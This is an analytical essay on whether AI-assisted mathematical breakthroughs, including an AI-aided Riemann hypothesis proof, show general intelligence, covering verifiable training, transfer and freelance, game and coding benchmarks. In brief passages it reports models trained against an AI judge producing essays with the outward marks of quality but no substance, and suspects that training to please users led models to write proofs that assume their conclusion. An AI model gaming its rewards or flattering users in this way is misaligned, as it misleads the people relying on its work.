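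The 99.3 percent figure assumes that the attempts are independent and that each has the same chance of success. Suppose instead that 0.1 percent is an average over ten theorems, and that the model can prove one of them 1 percent of the time and the other nine never. After 5,000 attempts at each theorem, the model will almost certainly have proved only one of the ten. Repeated attempts can make a rare success reliable, but only if the model has some chance of coming up with the ideas the proof needs.

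Checking a result that has not yet been formalized in Lean can take a lot of effort, as Claude's August work on the zeros of the zeta function shows. After its first 650 ideas failed, the staff told it to try again. According to ČT24, Claude and its copies then spent about a day and a half on the problem and ran some 2,400 commands, comparing their calculations with known results. Once it had an answer, Claude had its copies look for counterexamples, downloaded 54 papers to see whether anyone had already published the result, and derived it again by a separate route. It also recommended that a human expert check the work.

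Few mathematicians would work through 650 bad ideas. Thomas Bloom, who reviewed the unit distance proof, says AI often gets its most surprising results by "persevering down the paths that a human may have dismissed" (quoted in Marcus, *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*). Such persistence helps only where failed attempts use few resources and are easy to recognise.

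### Which other fields are like this

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei proposes a "law" that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He lists five properties that help: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one takes seconds, many checks can run at once, the score closely follows the quality of the solution, and solutions can be ranked from better to worse. Mathematical proofs lack the last property because they are either right or wrong, but a developer can get a graded score by averaging over many problems.

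Patel thinks another property, "grindability", matters as much. It is easy to check whether an online order went through, yet AI had been slow to learn to use websites. A developer cannot send a thousand copies of a model through Amazon's checkout at once, because the site would block them, and building a replica of every website takes a lot of work. With code, however, a developer can save a project and start hundreds of copies from that exact point. Since the copies all began in the same state, whatever the successful ones did differently must explain their success. Nobody can replay a day on the stock market or the founding of a company in this way.

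Patel called this a naive theory from somebody outside the AI companies, and GPT-6 Astra's results on OSWorld 2.0 suggest that developers have since worked around part of the problem. But the theory still explains why it is not enough for a task to be checkable.

Mathematics has other advantages too. Its problems are self-contained, so a model needs no knowledge of a particular office or customer. Mathematicians have written down most of what they know, and a failed proof harms nobody. Other kinds of work share these advantages to very different degrees:

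| Work | How soon can someone judge the result? | Can a model retry from the same start? | What does a failure cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Minutes to hours, in Lean | Yes | Computing time |
| Programming | Minutes, as far as the tests go | Yes | Computing time, until people rely on the program |
| Breaking a cipher | Often seconds | Yes | Computing time |
| Laboratory biology | Days to years | Partly | Materials and staff time |
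| Editing | At once, but readers disagree | Yes | A reader's time |
| Management | Months or years, if ever | No | Other people's money and jobs |

Theoretical computer science is closest to mathematics, because its researchers prove theorems about abstract computing devices. Defector reported that AI had produced many major results there within a few weeks. Cryptography shares only some of mathematics' advantages. Anyone can confirm that an attack works by using it to read a secret message, but no test can show that a cipher will resist every future attack. Physicists need experiments to decide between rival theories, and Defector mentions an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens (fragments of text) without arriving at a realistic quantum theory of gravity. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), AI made major gains more slowly in biology than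 in mathematics because biology depends on laboratory work.

Editing and writing suit these methods poorly for another reason, which is that a model may not be a reliable checker. Models can tell a mediocre student essay from a good one, but Sanderson said they cannot tell a good student essay from one that people would want to read, and may prefer the less insightful of the two. Patel added that training against such a judge produces essays that have the outward marks of quality but no substance. This is the 1 percent problem again, with a checker that probably errs far more often.

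Management has almost none of the advantages that mathematics has for training. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that workplace tasks are often tied to other tasks and other people, that goals can change along the way, and that people may disagree afterwards about whether the work was done well. Most benchmarks leave such tasks out because they are hard to score. The easiest tasks to train on are therefore also the easiest to measure, and published scores come mostly from the kinds of work in which AI has improved fastest. The computer scientist Cal Newport, whom Marcus also quotes, compares OpenAI's choice of showcase problems to a drunk looking for his keys under the streetlight.

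### How much can be "definitely tested"

Yudkowsky accepts that the methods behind the Riemann proof depend on testing, but those methods still alarm him. In the statement Mowshowitz reproduced, he compares the proof to a private company's announcement that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 percent. Weapons need about 90 percent, so the uranium is not an immediate danger, but the same production line might be able to enrich it further.

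He also answers the common objection that AI companies choose their problems after the fact. Until November, one could suspect that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to suit it. But for decades people had named the Riemann hypothesis, more often than any other problem, as the sign to watch for. This is a good answer to the objection, but it does not show that AI would do as well outside mathematics, since the people who named the hypothesis were still choosing a problem from the field that suits AI best.

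"Definitely test" also includes tests that take years. Wei gives the example of a diet of nothing but bison and broccoli. Anyone can propose it in a second, but a study could take years to settle whether it is healthy. Current training needs thousands of scored attempts, so a test that slow is nearly useless for it. Yudkowsky's claim is much stronger if "test" means one that is quick and cheap. It then still covers a great deal, including most software and the parts of AI research where a short experiment shows whether a change improved a model.

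People can also make more work checkable. Wei notes that writing an answer key or a good set of test cases in advance makes slow checking fast. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation*, a 2025 paper, turns open-ended requests into multiple-choice questions so a program can score the model's choice. But somebody still has to decide which answer is right, and choosing the best of several essays is a different skill from writing one.

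Protein design is a good test of Yudkowsky's claim, because a laboratory can check fairly quickly whether a new protein sticks to its target. On 24 November, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that the company's general-purpose models could design proteins using only reasoning and code. GPT-6.2 received the structures of five target proteins, each marked where a small new protein should attach, and wrote programs that generated suitable shapes. A specialised biology model then proposed the chemical sequences, and others helped choose which candidates to make.

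OpenAI's partner Onava tested 322 candidate proteins, and 35 of them (10.9 percent) bound to their targets, according to Infobae's *OpenAI afirmó que GPT-6 diseñó proteínas que se unieron a cinco objetivos* (2026). One target had 18 successes and another had 1. In a separate experiment, GPT-6.2 redesigned the parts of six small antibodies that bind to their targets, and 128 of the 182 new versions still bound. At a success rate of 10.9 percent, testing 20 candidates gives about a 90 percent chance of finding at least one that works. The same arithmetic applies to proofs, but checking a protein takes materials and laboratory time.

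The results are strong evidence that general models can do difficult work outside mathematics and code. UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of its protein designs bound to targets* reports that some scientists suspect the models partly reproduce their training data. One finding described by Infobae counts against this: for a new shape, the model proposed two sequences that differed in 44 positions, and both showed signs of binding. UA.News also reports that Claude models beat specialised protein models at predicting the sequences of little-known bacterial proteins. *General-purpose language models are neurosymbolic reasoners able to annotate proteins from sequence* (2026), by a researcher at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, found that general models could work out features of a protein's function from its sequence alone, but did not compare them with specialised methods.

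But OpenAI's models were very uneven within biology. On a test of building proteins around a required fragment, the company's latest internal model succeeded 43.7 percent of the time, against 27.8 percent for a specialised model, RFdiffusion. On predicting a whole protein's structure from its sequence, it scored 0.38 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the specialised ESMFold2 scored 0.93, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 称 GPT-6 无需“外援”即可设计蛋白质，实验室初步验证有效*. Researchers can check such predictions against known structures, and ESMFold2's score shows that AI can learn to make them. So this is the kind of task that Yudkowsky expects AI to master, and he may well be right. But the general model did not gain this ability just by being good at other hard tasks, as one would expect from Wang's argument.

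### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Wang's argument holds only if the benefits of mathematical training carry over to work that nobody can score, as well as to other checkable tasks. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck believes they will. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers explain why math is the road to AGI*, he argues that one mistake can ruin a long proof, so a model that writes such proofs has to notice and fix its own errors, a skill that is useful everywhere. He compares this to why schools teach mathematics to pupils who will never prove a theorem. He also says OpenAI's training methods are not specific to mathematics.

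Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of transfer directly in *Where and What to Reward?*. They trained copies of a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same recipe and 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. Some copies trained on competition mathematics, and a program checked their final answers. Others trained on ordinary chat requests, and a reward model, a second AI trained on human preferences, rated their replies. The researchers then tested every copy on mathematics, coding and conversation. The conversation score is the percentage of replies that an AI judge preferred to a reference model's, adjusted for length.

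| Training | Mathematics | Coding | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Mathematical training did carry over to other tasks. It raised the coding score by 24 points, though the prompts contained almost no programming, and it raised the conversation score from 4.3 to 29.9. The conversation gain was about 45 percent of the gain from training on chat, and about 71 percent on a second conversation test.

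More practice on questions with checkable answers did not raise conversation scores to the level that chat training reached. Another model, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, scored only 30.3 on conversation, compared with 61.2 for the copy trained on chat. When the researchers then trained the chat copy on mathematics, its conversation score fell to 52.2. The same gap appeared with a larger model and with a different AI judge, although that judge gave every model lower scores.

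Surprisingly, the copy that trained only on chat, and never saw an answer key, did about as well at mathematics as the copy that trained on mathematics (last row of the table). Perhaps both kinds of training mostly drew out abilities that the model had already picked up in pretraining. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) cites other evidence for this view. If this view is right, some of what looks like transfer from mathematics would have appeared after almost any sensible training, and Bubeck's comparison with school mathematics is misleading.

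It is uncertain how far this applies to frontier models. Yin and colleagues used small models that gave a single reply without reasoning at length, and they did not test long projects. Training that lasts months and rewards arguments hundreds of pages long might instil habits that training on 5,000 competition problems cannot. Still, the experiment suggests that training on checkable tasks helps with uncheckable ones, but that much of the improvement comes only from less reliable feedback on the uncheckable work itself.

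### Ideas that a quick test would have rejected

Even within mathematics, some of the most valuable work could not be checked when people did it. Patel's example is group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, whose worth took about a hundred years to become clear. Sanderson told Patel that it began with the search for a formula to solve fifth-degree equations. In the eighteenth century, Joseph-Louis Lagrange suggested studying such equations by swapping the variables in an expression and seeing whether its value changed. The sum a + b + c + d never changes, whereas ab + cd takes three different values. This did not solve the problem, and most mathematicians of the time were more interested in physics.

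About fifty years later Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists. Évariste Galois, still a teenager, realized that mathematicians should study the symmetries themselves, but he wrote up his ideas badly, and reviewers rejected them several times. He died after a duel. Roughly twenty years passed before Joseph Liouville saw value in his notes, and another twenty before Camille Jordan turned them into something like the modern theory. In the twentieth century Murray Gell-Mann used that theory to predict the existence of quarks.

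A program that rewarded solutions to open problems would not have rewarded Galois's work, because Abel had already settled the main question. The human reviewers did not reward it either. Sanderson wondered whether one could instead reward theories that explain a lot with a few small concepts, but he did not think this would be easy.

Feedback can also favour the wrong theory. In the third century BC, Aristarchus proposed that the Earth goes round the sun. Patel notes that Athenians dismissed the idea because the stars would then appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them do so. He points out in *Terence Tao* that when Copernicus revived the idea, his circular orbits predicted the positions of the planets less accurately than Ptolemy's Earth-centred system. A training program that rewarded accurate predictions would have favoured Ptolemy's system. Patel still expects AI to learn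 to recognise such ideas, since people somehow manage it, but he thinks this will take something different from today's training on verifiable rewards.

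## Proving theorems and inventing concepts

People remember Galois for inventing group theory, not for solving a problem someone else had set. Some observers conclude that we should look for general intelligence in an AI's ability to form new concepts rather than to prove famous theorems. They argue that a machine could prove a great many theorems without forming any new concepts. If they are right, Wang's ranking is wrong even within mathematics, because it puts the proof of the Riemann hypothesis at the top, where the invention of group theory belongs.

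### Where an idea comes from

TsviBT, whose definition of AGI depends on where new methods come from, has argued for this view at length. *Do confident short timelines make sense?* is a 2025 debate between TsviBT and Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher who at the time gave roughly even odds that AI would be rapidly improving itself by 2029.

Tsvi separates copying an idea from having it "originarily", which means that it arises in the thinker's own mind, even if other people have already had it. A small child works out largely alone what a chair is, and only afterwards learns the word for it. Tsvi thinks language models do not learn this way, because they take the concept from people who already had it. Models also cannot easily learn how to form concepts from their training data, because mathematicians, apart from a few writers such as George Pólya and Jacques Hadamard, publish the finished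 argument and leave out the false starts and half-ideas that led to it.

In an online exchange about AI's mathematical discoveries, Tsvi described much of the progress as "chewing through bits of algebraicness". Algebraicness is Tsvi's own word, and seems to mean the part of a problem that can be solved by applying known operations to known objects. For example, solving 3x + 5 = 20 requires choosing among permitted operations, but no new idea about numbers. A research problem can contain a huge amount of algebraicness and remain unsolved because nobody had the patience to work through it or found the right combination of operations. Tsvi expects AI to make large gains on algebraic work, but thinks those gains reveal little about whether AGI is near. Tsvi would consider an AI originating mathematical concepts itself "a fairly strong indicator of general intelligence", because much of that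 work is not algebraic.

Tsvi also warns against reasoning from the easy members of a category to the hard ones. "Mathematical research" covers both a routine extension of a known theorem and the invention of a field. Similar variation affected AI's results at the Olympiad. Sanderson told Patel that since 2024 AI has solved the contest's geometry problems by something like brute force, in one case in 19 seconds, while the more playful combinatorics problems remained difficult. The 2024 exam had two of those, and Sanderson said AI would have won gold a year earlier if it had included more geometry instead.

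Someone later asked whether AI's solutions to Erdős problems 205 and 1051 had changed Tsvi's mind. Tsvi, who had not studied the results, answered "Very little / hard to evaluate" and added that thinking of a concept that mathematicians find interesting is a much narrower achievement than proving something nobody had proved. That was a fair reply about those problems, because Litt, in an interview with Epoch AI early in 2026, put the open problems that AI had solved so far at about the level of an easy or medium Olympiad question. The same reply would be a poor one about the later unit distance result or Riemann proof.

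### Demski's replies

Demski conceded that the models of the time could discuss category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, as well as a good textbook does, but made basic mistakes once a question departed from textbook examples. When Demski asked for proofs of new theorems, the models usually assumed what they were supposed to prove, and newer versions made the same error in ways that were harder to spot. Demski suspected that training models to satisfy the user caused some of these mistakes. The proofs of 2026 suggest that the mistakes were fixable, whatever their cause.

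Demski argued that creativity comes in degrees and that models have a little of it. He cited an experiment by Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, who trained models on the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and found that they could sometimes write down its code. This is like seeing only that 2 gives 7, 3 gives 10 and 5 gives 16, then stating the rule "triple it and add one". Tsvi replied that this only connects a label to mental elements the model already has, which in the example would be tripling and adding.

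Demski's better argument doesn't depend on AI being creative. The "deductive closure" of human knowledge is everything that follows from what people already know. An AI that could reach all of it would outdo every expert on most questions, even if it never invented a concept. Demski added an "inductive closure", which also includes any patterns one can infer from the facts.

The deductive closure is too generous a limit if taken literally, because the usual axioms of mathematics already imply every theorem that anyone will ever prove from them, including those people could find only after inventing a new theory. The length of the search limits a prover, and a good concept shortens it. The dispute is therefore about how far a fast and knowledgeable searcher can get with existing concepts.

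The Riemann proof is awkward for Tsvi whether or not it contains an important new concept that Claude supplied. If it does, Tsvi underestimated the models. If it doesn't, existing concepts are enough to prove much more than most mathematicians believed, as Demski suspected. But in that case Tsvi's main claim would still stand, because AI would have proved the Riemann hypothesis without the ability that Tsvi thinks AGI requires.

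Demski also argued that AI could speed up its own development without this kind of creativity, by taking over programming and other routine research work. Tsvi answered that the missing ideas are the sort that "you usually get 0 of in your life", so giving researchers more free time would not produce them much faster.

### Linking mountains and building them

Sanderson draws a related distinction using Fermat's Last Theorem. Fermat claimed in the seventeenth century that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand the statement, but every known proof relies on two large theories. One concerns elliptic curves, which are the solutions of certain cubic equations. The other concerns modular forms, which are highly symmetric functions. In the 1980s mathematicians showed that any solution to Fermat's equation would produce an elliptic curve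 that matches no modular form. Andrew Wiles then proved that every curve of the relevant type matches one, so no solution exists.

Sanderson calls the two theories mountains. People had to build both over generations before anyone could ask the question that connects them. He told Patel in June that he was beginning to see signs of models finding such connections. Building a new mountain seemed to him a different skill, far from the kind of intelligence models then had.

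AI models had already linked different areas of mathematics. Castelvecchi (2026), in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, reported that mathematicians saw glimpses of original thought in a model's solution to Erdős problem 1196 because it connected subfields in a surprising way. In the same article, Bubeck recalled that a year earlier people had suspected that language models "could never go beyond their training data".

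The line between linking and building is blurry, though. Litt told Epoch AI that there is a continuum from applying a well-known technique to developing a new one, and that a new technique is arguably a hundred existing things put together. He had not seen models develop philosophies and analogies, as mathematicians do, but he wondered whether these just compress many absorbed ideas into something small enough for a person to keep in mind.

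Linking also depends on someone having built the right theories. In a comment under *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?*, the mathematician Peter Shor remarks on how often a theorem from one field turns out to be just what another field needs. His gut feeling is that this happens because the people who developed the first field had good taste, and he asks whether it would continue if computers chose the directions. An AI that could only link would depend on the theories people have already built. There are so many of these that it could keep finding links for a long time.

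Few jobs require founding a branch of mathematics, so an AI that never did so could still meet most economic definitions of AGI. Tsvi would answer, citing the child and the chair, that everybody forms concepts, and geniuses do it where nobody has before. A new employee forms a small concept when they work out, without being told, that a firm has two kinds of difficult customer. But if that is the ability in question, advanced mathematics is an odd place to look for it, because one would have to separate it from a great deal of specialised knowledge.

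### Which kind the Riemann proof is

In March 2026 Tao told Patel that mathematicians value problems like the Riemann hypothesis because they are fairly sure that a solution needs new mathematics. Williams quotes him as then allowing that it might instead need "a new connection between two previously unconnected areas". The Algorithmic Bridge leaves out this alternative and says that Claude used a great deal of mathematics but does not seem to have invented a new kind. By Tao's fuller statement, a proof that connected two such areas would not have been disappointing.

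Early readings suggest that the proof links existing ideas on an extraordinary scale. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one hard estimate followed by two well-understood steps. The estimate keeps a certain weighted sum over primes from rising above a given level within certain long stretches of numbers. A zero of the zeta function to the right of the middle line would push the sum above that level somewhere in those stretches, so there are no zeros there. A known symmetry of the function then rules out zeros on the left.

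All the difficulty is in the estimate. It relies on the long chains of theta lifts, on Galois representations (which translate symmetries of equations into grids of numbers) and on bounds in the style of Iwasawa theory, which dates from the 1950s. People developed all of this mathematics. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, lists the published results that the Lean code uses. This list is weak evidence against originality, however, since a proof that introduced a new theory would also rely on published results.

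Explanations of the proof let readers follow the part that experts would have found familiar, but give the least detail where anything new is most likely to be. The 22 November version of Rubinstein's guide is 265 pages long and reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language, but does not prove any of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a short derivation of the Riemann hypothesis from an average of a sum over primes, but does not derive the arithmetic bound that the argument needs.

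The best candidate for a new idea, which Alpöge singled out, is Claude's proposal to chain about √X theta lifts in place of the repeated vanishing in Stepanov's method. Mathematicians have long used theta lifts and carried arguments over from Stepanov's simpler setting to the whole numbers, but using a thousand lifts in a row for this purpose appears to be new. Whether that counts as a new concept or a daring use of existing ones is partly a matter of taste.

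It is also uncertain how much of the conceptual work Claude did. Alpöge described one of the two ideas he combined in the toy setting as already "new and shocking". Strogatz, quoted on Off the Kuff, thought Alpöge had clearly played a central role in telling Claude which ideas to explore.

Maynard told Hindustan Times that it was too early to say how much of the proof is a "theory-building breakthrough" and how much uses existing techniques. The newspaper illustrates theory building with a calculator that cannot subtract three from two until somebody has thought of negative numbers. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's October result on the zeta function, often called the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which came with a 199-page paper written by AI. *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that human experts have unpacked this proof, unlike other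 recent AI proofs. One mathematician called the implications "staggering", although the proof turned out to use many familiar ideas.

### Methods that look natural in hindsight

Three months before the Riemann proof, Timothy Gowers of Cambridge, who won the Fields Medal in 1998, made the most careful proposal for a test. Gowers (2026) begins *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* by observing that most of the famous AI results up to August were examples or counterexamples. The Jacobian and unit distance results disproved conjectures. Another result concerned colouring the lines between every pair of points in a set. With two colours, six points guarantee a triangle with all three sides the same colour. OpenAI's model showed that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as the number of colours increases.

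The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* explains that this might matter because a proof has to cover every case, while a counterexample is a single object that can be found by repeated guessing. Gowers thinks the explanation lies elsewhere, since nearly all research involves looking for something that exists, even if it is only a useful intermediate statement. He suspects that models do well wherever the best method is to try many ideas, not necessarily new ones, until one works, as in some searches for examples. Experts often said that the AI results amazed them at first, but that they then realised a colleague with the right small hint could have found the argument quite easily.

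Gowers suggests that people may keep an advantage in having a "nose" for whether an approach is getting anywhere. Speed can replace this judgement in short searches but not in long ones. If each step of a proof offers ten plausible moves, a 12-step proof has a trillion possible paths, and a computer that tries a billion a second would get through them in 17 minutes. For a 30-step proof, it would need about 30 trillion years. A mathematician who can reliably rule out seven of the ten moves at each step would leave only about 200 trillion paths for the 30-step proof, which the same computer could try in under three days.

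In August Gowers did not think models had this sense of which approaches are promising. ChatGPT 5.6 Pro would report that it had reduced his question to a much narrower one. This sounded promising at first, but after five such reports there was no obvious progress. Like Tsvi, he noted that published proofs leave out the thinking that produced them. He also argued that a model able to search widely is under little pressure to learn to search selectively, and suggested penalising dead ends during training to see whether that changes which problems the model can solve.

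Gowers's test is whether models can prove theorems by methods that are new, surprising and hard to stumble on by accident, and that "with hindsight come to seem beautiful and natural". His example from human mathematics is the cap-set problem, which asks how many points one can choose from a grid, three points wide in every direction, without any three lying on a line. Until 2016, the best results had not ruled out that the largest possible share of the grid shrinks quite slowly as the number of dimensions grows. A short argument with polynomials then showed that it shrinks exponentially. Gowers had never thought of trying anything like that argument, and a flurry of work followed as people discovered what else the technique could do.

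The Riemann proof weakens part of Gowers's description, because the hypothesis concerns infinitely many zeros and no single example could establish it. It is harder to say whether the proof passes his test. Alpöge expected the √X chain to make fellow mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but added, "And yet, what else could it be?" The hypothesis implies that the usual estimate of how many primes there are up to X is never wrong by much more than √X, so the square root does look natural afterwards. That is close to what Gowers asked for. But this is one collaborator's reaction, and we would need to know how many other suggestions failed to judge whether Claude could have stumbled on this one.

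Gowers also noted that a seemingly original idea may already be in the training data. He proposed testing weaker models that researchers had partly shielded from the mathematical literature. Hassabis had a similar idea, which was to train a system only on what physicists knew by 1911. The weakness of both proposals is that withholding the literature also withholds much of what makes a model capable.

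### A correct proof that explains little

Many mathematicians also complained that the Riemann proof explained too little. Maksym Radziwill, quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, said that the object of mathematics is the question "why?" and that "this doesn't answer it at all". Tao, quoted by The New Indian Express, appreciated the progress but said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did". He compared it to strip-mining, which yields all the fruits and leaves the landscape barren. The same column cites William Thurston, who wrote in 1994 that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people think more clearly about mathematics.

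De Toffoli and Duede go furthest in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, denying that the AI results are proofs at all. They hold that a proof must be something people can share and understand, and that it must give them insight. Even if this is right about what mathematicians value, it shows little about AI, because it concerns what people got from the work. A proof that no one understands might still contain a beautiful new concept that no one has noticed.

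The complaint has some bearing on the machine's abilities, because a person with a powerful new concept can usually use it to explain an argument more briefly. The first release was enormous, but Claude helped to shorten it drastically within days, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with the help of three AI systems. Models evidently help somewhat in producing understanding as well as proofs. Pixton (2026), a mathematician at the University of Michigan, wrote in August that talking to models had that year become a net gain for his own mathematical understanding, though still a small one. Most of the benefit came from faster coding and literature searches, which had never taken up much of his time.

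### Moving the goalposts

People who are impressed by the Riemann proof often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts. As soon as AI does something, they say, sceptics decide that it never required intelligence. The dates show how far this is true of the tests above:

| Test | Who proposed it, and when | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Olympiad gold | Patel, 2023 | Reached in 2025 |
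| Proving the Riemann hypothesis | Many people, over decades | Done by a mathematician and an AI |
| New concepts that mathematicians adopt | Tsvi, 2025 | Not shown |
| Building a new field | Sanderson, June 2026 | Not shown |
| Surprising methods that seem natural afterwards | Gowers, August 2026 | Perhaps met in part |
| A proof that gives people insight | De Toffoli and Duede, after the Riemann proof | Work under way |

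The demand for new concepts predates the Riemann proof, so nobody invented it to explain the proof away. In August, The Algorithmic Bridge had written that solving the hypothesis "doesn't make one Riemann", since Riemann had to come up with it. But sceptics did turn to these harder tests as AI passed the easier ones, and they repeatedly underestimated what it could do. The Algorithmic Bridge (2026) notes that Litt's January assessment was obsolete by May. That month, Gowers (2026) wrote in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that everyone kept having to revise their estimates upwards. He had just watched the model produce a piece of doctoral-level research in about an hour, with no serious mathematical help from him.

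Litt told Epoch AI that the best way to judge how hard a problem was is often to look at the finished proof, but that when a model produced the proof, this tempts people to say the problem "wasn't that hard". Gowers's report that experts were amazed at first and then less so may be an example. The experts' later view could also be accurate, because an argument can turn out to be simpler than anyone expected.

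Chess is the usual example of a justified revision. People once took mastery of chess as a sign of general intelligence, because a person who plays well uses judgement that seems useful elsewhere. Deep Blue won largely by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing else, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess had been a bad test. Tsvi calls the general lesson the "missing update": when a model does something impressive, we should raise our estimate of the model but also lower our estimate of how much general intelligence the task needed. Demski largely agreed, having once expected that a machine able to converse as fluently as current models would understand much more than they do.

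The revision was sound for chess because people could explain how the machine had won and point to tasks where its method was useless. Nobody can yet do that for the Riemann proof, because the important part of it is still obscure and Claude, unlike Deep Blue, can do many other things, such as writing software. Without such an explanation, people could dismiss any success by saying the task was easier than it looked, and no success could ever count as evidence of general intelligence.

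This objection applies to Tsvi's own test. Tsvi said it would be "surprising / alarming / confusing" if mathematicians began taking concepts straight from models' reasoning and building theories on them, but added that such concepts might be available without much general intelligence. That may be true, but a sceptic who wants the test to count should say beforehand which concepts would be enough. One candidate is the use of long chains of theta lifts, which number theorists could find solve problems that Alpöge and Claude never considered, much as the cap-set technique spread after 2016.

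## What current systems still do worse than people

Nobody yet knows how much of the Riemann proof came from general ability. Looking at what models do badly is a more direct way to judge the size of the gap. The third step of Wang's argument is that models already have the intelligence for ordinary work and lack only knowledge, tools and practice. If so, a model given a full brief, the right software and plenty of time should seldom fail.

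### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) comes close to testing this with 240 projects, most of them jobs that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. Each project includes a brief, the files the freelancer worked from and the finished product. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the brief and the files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the professional's. The human level is 100 percent by definition.

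In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the projects, or 2.5 percent. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, so they were mostly cheap ones. Alexandr Wang, a senior author on the paper, wrote thirteen months later that superintelligence was arriving.

Many of the failures were basic. Agents submitted empty files, an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes, and pictures of a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

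The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent by the summer of 2026. The Center gave its agents more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise their drafts, so a lack of tools can't explain most of the remaining failures. The briefs also contained what a freelancer had needed to know. The agents had trouble using the programs well and seeing what was wrong with their results. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude 3D model that looked nothing like it. Fable 5 made an engagement ring that looked good overall but had flawed prongs.

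This counts against the third step, though not decisively, because almost any inability could turn out to be a lack of practice. The speed of improvement favours Wang. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model scored 41.3 percent in November, against 17.9 percent for Fable 5.1, which had come out ten weeks earlier. The success rate has doubled about every three months since the first results. It can double at most once more, and the best model still falls short of the professional on nearly three projects in five.

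The Center also found that the models' success stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer, whereas it would fall if human effort were a good measure of difficulty for AI. Models finished some coding and digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but failed at transcribing music or trying out a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly. So even the simplest version of Wang's ranking, which orders tasks by the time a person needs, does not predict what AI can do in freelance work.

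### Games without instructions

Knowledge of particular trades and programs helps with freelance projects, but it helps very little with ARC-AGI-3, the latest of Chollet's tests. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Nobody tells the player what the keys do or what counts as winning. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

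The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with a typical person who finished the same level, and the formula squares the ratio. If the person took 10 actions, a model that takes 20 gets 25 percent for the level and one that takes 100 gets 1 percent. The Foundation's statement that people can solve every game means only that at least two of ten members of the public finished each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

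When the test began in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 percent in July and GPT-6 Astra 62.7 percent in September. Mowshowitz gives the November scores as 70.3 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 79 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores all come from the standard setup, which is the same for every company's models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent on a setup adapted to OpenAI's models.

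OpenAI's account of its July experiments explains most of the difference. At the time, the standard program deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the history grew long enough, the oldest moves disappeared too. OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, replaces older material with a summary when space runs out. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

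The effect on Astra was even larger. According to TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7 percent on the adapted setup with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points above its best standard score. Remembering earlier work evidently mattered much more than thinking for longer. Neither setting contains any information about the games, so the perfect score is good evidence that models can learn unfamiliar games. The standard score also depends on how well a model writes notes to itself. People keep their memories between moves without trying, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them.

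ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that on the adapted setup Astra needed fewer actions than the median human finisher on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI in this way even after models began finishing the games. But Astra's best run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 each, while a human tester cost about $13 per game plus $5 for finishing it. The games also have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of life.

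### Code that a maintainer would accept

Wang described coding as nearly solved, but Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, calls it "far from solved" in *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026). Its benchmark uses requirements written by maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter an open-source project. According to *Introducing FrontierCode*, which launched the first version, more than 20 maintainers took part and each task took about 40 hours of effort. A solution that breaks a requirement the maintainers consider essential scores zero, and other solutions get a weighted score, so the human standard is what a good maintainer would accept.

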